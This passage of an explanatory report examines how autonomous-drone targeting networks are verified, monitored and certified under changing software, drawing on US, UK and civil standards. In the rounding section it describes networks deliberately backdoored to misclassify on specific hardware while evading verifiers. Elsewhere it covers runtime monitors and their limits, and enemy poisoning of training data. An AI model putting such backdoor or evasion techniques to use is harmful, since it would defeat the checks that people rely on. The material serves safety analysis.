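Researchers now compare such tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The original checks had taken between seconds and days, and some never finished. The tools proved that the network satisfied the property in 139 checks and found a counterexample in the other 47.

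The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with bounds like the tighter ones above. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition, or 93.8%. Almost a third of these checks concerned tiny networks that classify sentences, and without them the rate is 90.9%. The results for individual groups of networks vary much more:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
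|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Right advice for ranges of flight data | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium image classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after slight changes to all pixel values | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after slight changes to all pixel values | 123 | 0 | 77 |
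| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after changes of up to 1–15 per pixel value | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size does not determine how hard it is to verify. The transformers, which use more complicated arithmetic, were harder to verify than a classifier roughly 2,000 times larger. The traffic-sign networks are the most worrying example for a drone, because they are designed for devices with little power. They classified between 82% and 96% of ordinary German test signs correctly, but no tool could prove any property of them. In 36 of 45 checks, the winning tool found an alteration that made the network misclassify a sign.

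These rates do not measure how many ordinary pictures a verifier could handle, because the people who set the checks often removed the easy ones. A better estimate comes from six networks that researchers had trained to make proofs easier. One of them classified 83.5% of 10,000 small colour pictures correctly. For 66.0%, the verifier could also prove that the answer stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. Training the same type of network for changes of up to 8 lowered the proved share to 35.5% and the accuracy to 57.2%, which would be of little use on a drone.

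Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, while the winner reported 123. The organisers could not easily tell whether ACT was right, because that set of checks leaves out nearly all pictures with known counterexamples. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

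The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 checks with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, so AI-written software may make verification more accessible. A weapons authority would want to check such software's proofs independently too.

### Whether proof can replace testing

The argument for replacing tests with proofs is that a proof covers all inputs in a range, while a test covers only one. Proof works well for ACAS Xu because its inputs describe the speeds and positions of two aircraft, so engineers can translate a rule about aircraft directly into ranges of numbers.

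The drone's inputs are pixels, and engineers cannot write a formula that identifies a civilian vehicle or a tank from pixels. Without such a formula, they cannot state the property that the drone never attacks a civilian vehicle. If they had one, they could install it instead of the network.

Most image checks in the competition avoid this problem by starting from a picture with a known label. The property to be proved is that the label doesn't change if the pixels change slightly. Proofs for 4,000 pictures of civilian vehicles would cover those pictures and others very close to them, but not a picture of a tractor from a new angle. One set of checks allows the camera to move, but only by distances such as 0.01 millimetres and angles such as 0.00025 degrees.

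A stable label is not necessarily correct. A network that labelled every picture "tank" would be perfectly stable. Engineers still need labelled pictures to check the network's answers, and field trials to measure how often it is wrong.

Another approach is to describe the scene with a few numbers and use a second network to generate the image from them. Ladner and colleagues include networks that generate an image of a road with a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle. The verifier can then check a small range of distances at once. However, the proof covers only images that the second network can generate. If that network never generates dusty scenes, the proof doesn't cover them, so engineers would have to validate the network as they would a simulator.

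Proofs can still answer narrower questions better than tests can. In an earlier example, a fault in the camera driver added 16 to every pixel. Engineers could take each stored picture of a tractor and try to prove that no uniform brightening or darkening of up to 16 would raise its tank score to 0.90. This is much easier than allowing every pixel to change separately, because only one number varies, as in the toy network. A successful proof would cover the known fault and every smaller one of the same type.

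### Differences between the proof and the chip

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a chip rounds its results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or weights. Later tools allowed for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, because the tools still prove properties of the ideal network rather than the one on the device.

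Even the order of additions can matter. In double precision, a common format for fractional numbers, a computer can calculate

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In the first sum, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. Both sums are equal in exact arithmetic, and a chip that does many additions in parallel might use either order.

Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger. The networks behave well in exact arithmetic but misclassify inputs on a device that adds numbers in a certain order or with a certain precision. None of the verifiers they tested detected the trigger.

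The researchers sabotaged these networks, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks change much from one chip to another. The experiment matters for weapons because a supplier or an intruder could control the weights and know which chip the drone uses. If a network has not been sabotaged, engineers could leave a margin by proving that the score stays below 0.88 and showing separately that the chip's rounding cannot add more than 0.02.

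The competition's organisers faced the same difficulty. They ran every supposed counterexample on one fixed software setup and put those that missed the output condition by no more than 0.0001 in a separate category. They acknowledge that some borderline cases could still give different results on another setup.

Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, may offer a solution. Szász and colleagues note that its rounding error has a known limit, which would allow proofs that hold on the device. The drone's compressed network already stores its weights as whole numbers. Engineers would have to verify this compressed network, rather than the larger one it came from, using the chip's rounding rules.

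### Reusing a proof after an update

Retraining also changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies, but it may still help the verifier find a new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that stores the splits from the old proof and starts the new one from them.

In the toy example, the first proof took three calculations. The one for the whole range failed, so the verifier did one for each half. With the stored split, it can start with the two halves. IVAN also removes splits that helped little and prioritizes those that helped most. In a small example from Ugare and colleagues, reusing the splits cut the number of calculations from nine to five, and IVAN's full method cut it to three.

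The main experiments on IVAN used compressed copies of networks, with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than verifying from scratch.

| Networks | 16-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Handwritten digits (two networks) | 3.1–4.4 | 1.7–2.0 |
| Small colour pictures (three networks) | 1.9–3.2 | 1.3–1.8 |

The gain was largest on some of the hardest checks. In the best case, IVAN took 1.73 seconds instead of 75.54.

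Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16, and IVAN saved less time on the 8-bit copies. Retraining on pictures of tanks with cages could change the weights even more, so IVAN may save even less time on the drone's network. If a full proof took a week, a tool 1.3 times faster would still need more than five days. IVAN also requires the old and new networks to have the same structure, so it could not reuse the proof if engineers added an infrared camera and extra units to process its images.

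Ugare and colleagues can guarantee that the old splits will work only if the update changes nothing but the last layer, and only by a limited amount. In simplified form, the limit is

largest safe change = margin of the old proof / largest output of the layer before

In the toy network, the margin is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and the largest output of a unit is 1. The property therefore still holds after any change of less than 0.20 in either of the last two weights. The increase from 0.3 to 0.55 was a change of 0.25, and it produced a counterexample.

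*SafeAdapt* (2026) uses a similar idea to restrict the update itself. Before retraining, it calculates a region of weights in which a proved property holds, and training must then stay inside that region. In principle, this could preserve a guarantee even for a model that learns in operation. But the simplest way to calculate the region gives looser bounds, and so a smaller region, in deeper networks, and tighter methods take more computing. A small region might not contain any weights that let the network recognise the new tanks. The method also protects only properties that someone has already proved, so it has the same difficulty with civilian vehicles.

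Engineers can also save time when they check the same network repeatedly. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that stores impossible combinations of unit states and reuses them in related checks. This made it up to 1.9 times faster, but the speedup doesn't extend to an updated network.

### Limits that a runtime monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor avoids the need to prove anything about the network. It lets the complex, unverified network fly the drone as long as a simple fallback controller that engineers trust could still keep the drone within its limits. The monitor switches to the fallback just before the fallback would lose that ability.

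Suppose the drone must stay inside the box that the operator drew. The fallback keeps the warhead safe and turns the drone back towards the centre. It needs room to turn, so the monitor has to switch at a certain distance from the edge:

d = v²/a + v·t + e

Here v is the drone's speed, a is its sideways acceleration in a turn, t is the delay before the turn begins, and e is the largest error in its position. With a speed of 30 metres per second, an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, a delay of half a second and a position error of 20 metres, the distance is

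90 + 15 + 20 = 125 metres

The monitor can enforce a time limit with a clock. If the drone is allowed to attack for 40 minutes, the monitor switches to the fallback when the time is up, and the fallback makes the warhead safe and flies the drone to a landing site. The monitor must switch earlier if the battery would otherwise run out on the way.

The drone has only one warhead, so a limit on the number of attacks matters for groups. Suppose eight drones search the same box and may make at most three attacks between them. A ground station could hold three electronic permits and send one to each of the first three drones to request one. The monitor would prevent each drone from arming its warhead until it had a permit. If the enemy jammed the radio, fewer drones would attack, but the total could not exceed three.

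Engineers can verify the monitor's rules much more easily than a network, because the rules are short and use only a few measured numbers. The monitor is particularly useful for a weapon that gets frequent updates. It enforces the same limits whatever new weights make the drone try to do, so its proof remains valid after each update.

This holds only if the monitor's assumptions remain true after the update. If a code patch raised the drone's top speed to 40 metres per second, the drone would need 160 + 20 + 20 = 200 metres to turn back, and a monitor that still switched at 125 metres would let it leave the box. The monitor also needs a reliable position, which jamming can falsify. It could compare the satellite position with an estimate from the gyroscopes and other motion sensors and switch to the fallback if they disagree, although that estimate becomes less accurate during a long flight.

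The monitor should also run on separate electronics, like the fuzing code, so that a crash of the main software cannot stop it. Every extra margin makes the drone lose part of the search area or abandon some legitimate attacks.

None of these limits prevents an attack on the wrong vehicle inside the drone's operating area. Suppose the drone is in the middle of that area, 15 minutes into its flight, and has a permit. The network gives a tractor a tank score of 0.95 for ten frames in a row. The position, time and number of attacks are all within limits, so the monitor allows the attack. To stop it, the monitor would have to recognise the tractor, which is a task nobody knows how to specify.

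Adding a second network to the monitor would catch some of these mistakes, as in the earlier example where two networks had to agree, but the monitor would then contain an unverified part. A simple measurement could help a little. For example, the monitor could block attacks on anything less than five metres long, which would protect most cars but not buses or lorries.

A monitor also has to run on every flight, whereas a network needs to be repaired and verified again only once after each change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) tested this alternative on controllers that had to avoid newly added obstacles. A small, targeted repair restored safety for all the obstacles within the time allowed, while retraining the whole controller often took too long. The paper claims an advantage over monitoring only for changes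 that are local and lasting. Engineers can include an obstacle in a proof because it has a position and a size, but they can't do the same for a new type of civilian vehicle.

### The X-62A test flights

The X-62A, a modified American F-16 fighter, shows how safeguards around a learned controller can let developers change it faster. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used the aircraft in a programme to teach AI software air combat. Developers first loaded the software into the aircraft in December 2022 and flew it several times over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

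Less than a year after loading the first software, the team flew practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, little more than a second from a collision if that was their closing speed.

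The aircraft has what its operators call a safety trip system. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory described the system as key to faster testing, saying the team could fly an AI agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

All these figures come from organisations that ran or supported the programme. They don't show how often the safety system intervened, or how many of the changed lines were in the learned controllers rather than ordinary code. The safety record is also short. By the 3/n rule, even 21 flights without an accident would only put the accident rate below about 1 in 7 per flight, and the software changed over the course of those flights.

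The flights are good evidence that a team can change a learned controller quickly while keeping a test aircraft safe. They are much weaker evidence about choosing targets, because the opponent in each dogfight was a known aircraft. ExecutiveGov (2024) quotes Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that testing AI in the air could begin, and that the lessons applied to any task for an autonomous system. This seems right for flight safety, where a monitor can measure height, speed and distance, but it does not extend to tasks such as telling a tank from a tractor.

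Later tests may come closer to that problem. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes upgrades that will let researchers test software with several types of real sensor besides the aircraft's existing infrared one. A safety trip system could keep the aircraft from crashing during such tests, but researchers would still have to compare the software's classifications with what was really there.

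## Certifying a weapon whose software keeps changing

Most standards for certifying weapon software assume that people wrote it by hand, and they call for checks of its requirements, design and code. These checks only partly apply to a trained network. An authority that approves the hypothetical drone in March must also decide whether that approval still applies when a new network arrives in April.

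### How the US safety standard grades the drone's targeting

American weapons programmes identify hazards and reduce risks under a military standard, MIL-STD-882. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), cites edition E of the standard, which the department issued in 2012 and amended in 2023.

Engineers first imagine a mishap, meaning unintended death, injury or damage, and ask how bad it could be. If the drone attacks a tractor, the driver may die, so the mishap belongs in the worst of four classes, "catastrophic". They then ask how much control the software has. In category 1, nobody and nothing else can detect the problem and step in. Category 2 leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. In category 3, someone or something else must complete the command, and there are several independent protections against each hazard. Software in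 category 4 only supplies information, and category 5 has no effect on safety. Together, the two answers give a level from 1 (most checks) to 5 (none):

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant, fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
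| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The drone's targeting function is at level 1. A runtime monitor that checks position and time doesn't change that, because it cannot recognise a tractor. A mechanism that could recognise one would move the function only to category 2, which is still level 1 when someone could die. Requiring an operator to confirm each strike might help to move it to category 3, but the drone would then no longer be an autonomous weapon.

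Level 1 requires engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to carry out in-depth safety testing. Level 2 drops the code analysis, level 3 also drops the design analysis, and level 4 requires only safety testing. The checks suit the drone's written attack rule much better than its weights:

| Check | Written attack rule | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | "Attack only at 0.90 or higher for ten frames" | Nobody can define a tank in pixels, so labelled pictures stand in |
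| Architecture | Shows which parts feed the rule | Shows which parts feed the network |
| Design | Explains how the rule works | Explains how training produced the weights, but not what they recognise |
| Code | A reviewer can read the rule | A reviewer can read the program that runs the network, but not the weights |
| Safety testing | Applies | Applies |

Reading 10 million weights at one per second, eight hours a day, would take a reviewer 347 days and would not reveal how the network classifies tractors. Formal proofs could replace some of the code analysis, but only for properties that engineers can state in numbers.

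The standard does not forbid a weapon whose developers skip these checks. If level 1 work is incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high. Its manager then either pays for the missing work or asks a senior official to accept the risk. This is an honest approach when nobody knows how to do a check. But if every weapon with a trained network is rated high for this reason, the rating no longer distinguishes well-tested networks from poorly tested ones.

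MIL-STD-882E also contains a task for reviewing proposed engineering changes for new hazards, which applies only if the contract includes it. Reviewers of a code patch can start from the changed lines and follow their effects, but after retraining they would have to consider every classification the network makes.

### Aviation and car standards

Civil aviation uses DO-178C, a 2011 software standard that military airworthiness authorities also draw on. It assigns software to one of five levels by how serious a failure would be. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, has 71 objectives, and level D has 26. Developers must link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. At level A, the tests must also exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

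This kind of coverage means little for a network. The program that runs it repeats a few instructions millions of times, so a handful of pictures can exercise nearly every line. Testers could instead treat each unit as a decision and require that it be both on and off at some point. In the toy network from the discussion of proofs, after retraining, the score was

score = 0.4 + 0.55 · max(0, x) + 0.3 · max(0, −x)

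Two tests, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, switch both units on and off, so coverage is 100%. The scores are 0.675 and 0.55, both under the attack limit of 0.90. But at x = 1 the score is 0.95, and the drone attacks. Full coverage can also miss faults in ordinary code, but there a programmer had a reason for each decision, and a reviewer can check it against the requirements. The point at which a unit in a network switches on usually doesn't correspond to anything in the requirements.

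DO-178C lets developers keep some data in a separate file and, under certain conditions, verify it separately from the program. A weights file seems to fit this provision, but developers would still have to show that its values are correct, and no requirement specifies what any single weight should be.

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked since 2019 on a joint aviation standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. The draft requires engineers to specify and check data, much as they do code. Developers describe the conditions in which the model will operate, work out what data those conditions call for, verify the trained model, and verify it again on the aircraft's hardware. The first edition covers only models that finish learning before installation, so the drone's monthly networks would qualify,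 since each is frozen, but a drone that learned in operation would not. Each monthly network would still have to go through the process.

Car makers ran into the same difficulty earlier. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, which found that learned components could satisfy much of the standard but not all of it. Some of the required techniques apply only to written code, the training data are always incomplete, and engineers cannot break a network down into smaller parts with separate functions, as the standard expects. The review concluded that such systems could not fully meet the safety standards of the time. That conclusion is now partly out of date, because the International Organization for Standardization has since published a separate document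 on AI in road vehicles. The gap in ISO 26262 is similar to the one in the American weapons standard.

### Changes under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 covers later changes more directly than these engineering standards do. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate verification and testing "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". The 2012 version specified a regression test. The 2023 version omits the term and requires the "best-available DoD means and methods", with automated tools where feasible. The purpose is the same, but the new wording gives testers more freedom to choose the method.

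The tests must also identify new operating states. DoD defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system, and a state transition matrix as a record of which states can lead to which others. Suppose the drone has four states:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
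| Attack | No | No | – | No |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

If a code patch lets the drone break off an attack and follow the vehicle again, the matrix entry for "attack to track" changes to "yes". Under the directive, a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. If another patch lets the drone land and wait beside a road, the drone has a fifth state, which needs its own tests.

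Retraining the network does not change this matrix. The drone can still go from tracking to attacking, but different vehicles may now trigger that step. A programme that looked only for new states could therefore miss a change that leads the drone to attack a tractor. The general duty to test changes still applies, and a broad reading of "revised operating state" might cover retraining. The armed services must also monitor whether changes in the design or the surroundings call for more testing, so a new season could require tests even if the software has not changed.

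Some changes also need a new senior review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A modified weapon that falls outside its earlier approval goes through both steps again. The officials consider changes to algorithms and target sets, as well as missions, operating environments and "expected adversarial countermeasures".

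The last of these could slow an urgent update. Suppose the enemy, which already paints stripes on its trucks, starts painting them on armoured personnel carriers too, and engineers retrain the drone's network to recognise them. If the original approval was based on the enemy using only nets and cages, the stripes are a new countermeasure, and the retrained drone might need two rounds of review. Yet the directive also requires the officials to verify, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

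| Change to the drone | New state or transition? | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the camera's timestamps | No | Probably not |
| Retrain for striped carriers | No | Depends on which countermeasures the approval covered |
| Add trucks to the target list | No | Yes, if the approval did not cover them |
| Let the drone break off and attack again | Yes | Possibly, because the algorithms change |

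Officials can meet the demands for both speed and review if they define the first approval broadly enough, because a variant needs no new review while it stays within what they approved. For example, they could approve in advance any retraining that teaches the software to recognize new paint on vehicle types already on the target list. The directive does not specify how to write such a scope or which tests each new version must pass to stay within it.

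Some weapons do not need a senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by intercepting incoming weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver applies to the review and its conditions, while the duty to test changes is in a separate section.

At a Senate hearing on the 2027 budget, Senator Joni Ernst said that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the 2023 directive was not designed for, according to Military Times. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and expected it to change more often in future. President Trump ordered a replacement in a June 2026 memorandum, but press reports do not mention the new version, so the 2023 directive is the latest known version.

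The same memorandum affects who may change a network. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify an AI system that national security agencies rely on. If the Pentagon enforces this, a supplier could not on its own install new weights on the drone and leave the authority with a certificate for software the drone no longer runs.

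### The Pentagon's rules for faster software

DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a general instruction on military software, took effect on 8 September 2026. DoW stands for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The instruction's definition of covered software includes firmware, and its procedures extend to embedded systems. It exempts software that the department funds as research or as a prototype, but only until that software enters acquisition or operational use.

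The instruction requires the armed services to operate automated pipelines, which are chains of programs that build, test and deliver each change. For example, if an engineer submitted new weights for the drone, the pipeline might compress them, build the firmware image, run it on 10,000 stored pictures, list the negative flips and reject the version if it made too many dangerous errors. The engineer would have the result within a few hours. The services must protect these pipelines as critical infrastructure, since anyone who controlled one could put a sabotaged network on every drone.

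Developers are to treat testing and security checks as "continuous activities, not final gates". That instruction is in tension with certification, which is a gate that approves a fixed version. Fielding the software still requires formal decisions, and testers must provide formal evidence for them by evaluating it in realistic conditions.

Operational testers must also accept validated automated results as evidence if those results have "sufficient operational fidelity". How strictly testers interpret "sufficient" matters because tests on stored images reveal little about how the software will perform in conditions those images don't show, such as a dusty road.

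DoW also requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security. Until then, the code counts as unverified input, and it goes through the same or similar tests as code written by people. A weapons programme may therefore use a language model to repair an old camera driver, but a person has to review the repair. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that developers could be held responsible if things go wrong.

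The rule is harder to apply to weights, because an ordinary training program produces them and the instruction does not settle whether the result is an AI-generated change. If it is, the human reviewer has to rely on the test results and can give the required signature without understanding much about the change.

The services must set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. This requirement covers the drone's network, but monitoring the network will be difficult unless the drone transmits its records before impact.

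Software teams must also record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". This covers a language model that wrote the driver and the pictures used to test it. It less clearly covers the drone's own network and the pictures used to train it, because that network is part of the software, not a tool used to generate or test it. The stated aim of making AI-driven components traceable suggests that the rule was meant to cover these too. Explicitly requiring teams to record the models installed in the product, and their training data, would remove the doubt.

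The instruction makes the software acquisition pathway, a set of purchasing rules for frequent releases, the preferred way to buy software. DoD's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025) had already confirmed that weapons programmes can use it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) question whether such pathways can keep pace with AI systems, which depend on data and models that keep changing.

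### More autonomous systems and fewer testers

Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how programmes collect data and test changes after the initial operational tests, and sets standards for that testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He argued that much of the office's work was redundant and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

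Halving this office leaves fewer independent people to decide which trials a new version needs and whether the results are convincing. It does not halve the number of trials, because the armed services run most tests themselves. If 20 weapons each received a new network every month, there would be 240 versions a year, or more than five for each remaining staff member, in addition to the staff's work on ships, aircraft and missiles. Automated pipelines could take over some of the routine comparison, but not the judgment of whether a test set resembles conditions at the front.

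The programmes are growing. The administration asked for $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops unmanned vehicles and autonomous weapons, up from $225 million the year before, Military Times reported. That would be a 244-fold increase if Congress approved it. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a post with a direct reporting line for a new manager of unmanned systems. Hegseth also announced a separate Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. It should be ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

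Approvals are already getting faster for weapons that defend against drones. Hegseth signed a memo on these systems on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that approvers will issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk.

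The department's release, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, bars repeat reviews for the same "system, configuration and use case", so the treatment of retraining depends largely on whether the weights are part of the configuration. If they are, a retrained interceptor is a new configuration, and the services may review it again. If they are not, someone first has to show that the retraining was a material change that created new risk, which is hard to do without the tests that a review would require. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

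The memo has a reasonable basis. A base without a working defence is also in danger, and an interceptor that fires at small drones over a military base usually puts fewer civilians at risk than an attack drone that hunts vehicles along a road. The same rules would be much harder to justify for the attack drone.

### An assurance case for every version

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British defence rules have long required one, usually called a "safety case". In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which applies to military AI in general, including weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for their use of AI, and it covers AI from planning through service to disposal.

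In the United States, Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and lists changes after which it must go back to them. In Britain, the people responsible for a system must keep its safety case valid for as long as it is in service. The American list is easier to check because, for example, an official can see whether trucks are among the approved targets. The British duty is better suited to gradual changes, such as a network losing accuracy as winter approaches, but somebody has to notice them.

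Researchers at the University of York published a method in 2021 for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. The method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages. Each stage produces evidence and an argument that links it to the next. If the drone's engineers retrained the network for striped carriers, they would have to go back through the case:

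| AMLAS stage | Question for the drone | After retraining for striped carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What does the network do, and what harm could it cause? | Check that the camera, area and targets are unchanged |
| Safety requirements | Which errors must stay rare, and in which conditions? | Add striped civilian vehicles |
| Data | Are the pictures relevant, complete, accurate and balanced? | Examine the new pictures and their labels |
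| Learning | Why this type of network and training? | Record the new training run |
| Verification | Does the network meet the requirements on unseen pictures? | Repeat all the tests |
| Deployment | Does it still meet them inside the drone? | Repeat on the drone's chip and in flight |

The second row shows where the method is most useful. Training on thousands of pictures of striped carriers could lead the network to associate stripes with carriers. It might then give a road-repair vehicle with warning stripes a score of 0.95. The old test set contains few such vehicles, so the regression test might not reveal the error. An engineer who has to restate the safety requirements is more likely to think of these vehicles than one who only reruns the old tests.

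AMLAS sets no error rate or number of trials, so a team that needed 30,000 clean encounters before still needs them or has to justify fewer. But the team does record in the safety case which earlier evidence it is reusing and why. For example, it might reuse the drone's turning distance because the flight software hasn't changed.

The writers of an assurance case can also convince themselves of something false. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must already be safe. A team that updates the drone's case every month could easily make the same assumption after eleven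 harmless updates and barely examine the twelfth.

Software could mark every claim in the safety case that depends on a changed file, so that nobody can keep the claim without reviewing it. Someone outside the team could also be paid to look for counterexamples, such as the road-repair vehicle, before reading the argument for safety. Both measures take people and time, which are scarce on a monthly cycle.

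### Approving a range of updates in advance

Medical regulators have tried to avoid a full review of every new model. A December 2022 change in US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Later updates that follow the plan need no new application. For instance, a company could use scans from new machines to retrain a program that finds tumours, as long as the program keeps its approved purpose and passes the agreed tests.

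A similar plan for the drone might let engineers retrain the network on new pictures of the same five classes of vehicle. They could not change the target list, the camera, the 0.90 limit or the rules about where the drone may fly. Every version would have to pass a test on pictures hidden from the engineers and then flight trials. An update that failed a test or went outside the range would go back to the authority.

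The tests need care even without an enemy. Suppose the plan allows each version to make up to 10% more dangerous errors than the one before, because small test sets cannot measure finer differences. After 12 updates, the error rate could be

1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times the original

Biostatisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed limit or with the first approved version, not just with the version before it.

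Repeated attempts cause another problem. Suppose the drone has permission to fly only over a closely confined area, where the authority accepts an error rate below 1 in 100 and requires 300 clean trials. A network with a true rate of 1 in 100 passes about 5% of the time. If engineers submitted 12 such networks in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

To keep the chance for the whole year at about 5%, the plan would need roughly 550 clean trials per version. The authority should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter as attempts accumulate.

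An adversary makes the plan's other assumptions harder to defend. A hospital's patients and scanners change, but not in response to a program's approval, whereas an enemy may repaint its vehicles the week after the drone passes its tests. The plan can still cover a type of change, such as new paint on known vehicles, without specifying the pattern. It cannot cover an enemy who starts to move troops in ordinary vans, because attacking vans would add a new target class and put civilians in much greater danger.

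The enemy can also influence the training data. If engineers collect pictures from the front, enemy troops could cover their carriers with the tarpaulins that local farmers use on tractors. The network would then learn from correctly labelled pictures of these carriers that such a tarpaulin is a sign of a target. An automated pipeline with advance approval would release an update that endangers farmers, unless the hidden test set contained enough tractors with tarpaulins to reveal the problem.

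Feedback is also weaker in war. Doctors and patients can report a medical program's mistakes, and the manufacturer can withdraw an update. An army may get no such reports, so a bad version of the drone's network could remain in service for months. The enemy could also learn from a public plan which changes the drone's engineers can respond to quickly and which need a long review. The authority would probably keep the plan secret, so outsiders could not check whether its limits were sensible.

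War pressures officials to approve whatever software is ready. Tests they agreed on beforehand are harder to weaken than tests they design while a unit is waiting for new drones. Approving updates in advance, subject to such tests, could therefore be stricter in practice than issuing a series of urgent waivers, provided the approval plan states what happens when a version fails.

The argument for advance approval works better for some updates than others. If the drone attacks only when the old and new networks agree, an update can barely increase wrong attacks, and a plan could approve it after short tests. But an update for striped carriers has to make the drone attack things it used to ignore. The most important evidence is how the new network treats striped vehicles that are not carriers, and nobody can put pictures of such vehicles into a plan before the stripes appear.

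The authority could approve the method, error limits and number of trials in advance, and have people approve the new test pictures for each update. Reviewers would look for pictures of civilian vehicles that share the new feature, such as road-repair trucks with warning stripes, and engineers could not release the network until they had tested it on these pictures. Choosing the pictures might take days, which is slower than a fully automatic release but much faster than two rounds of senior review.

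## Establishing which version a weapon runs and auditing it

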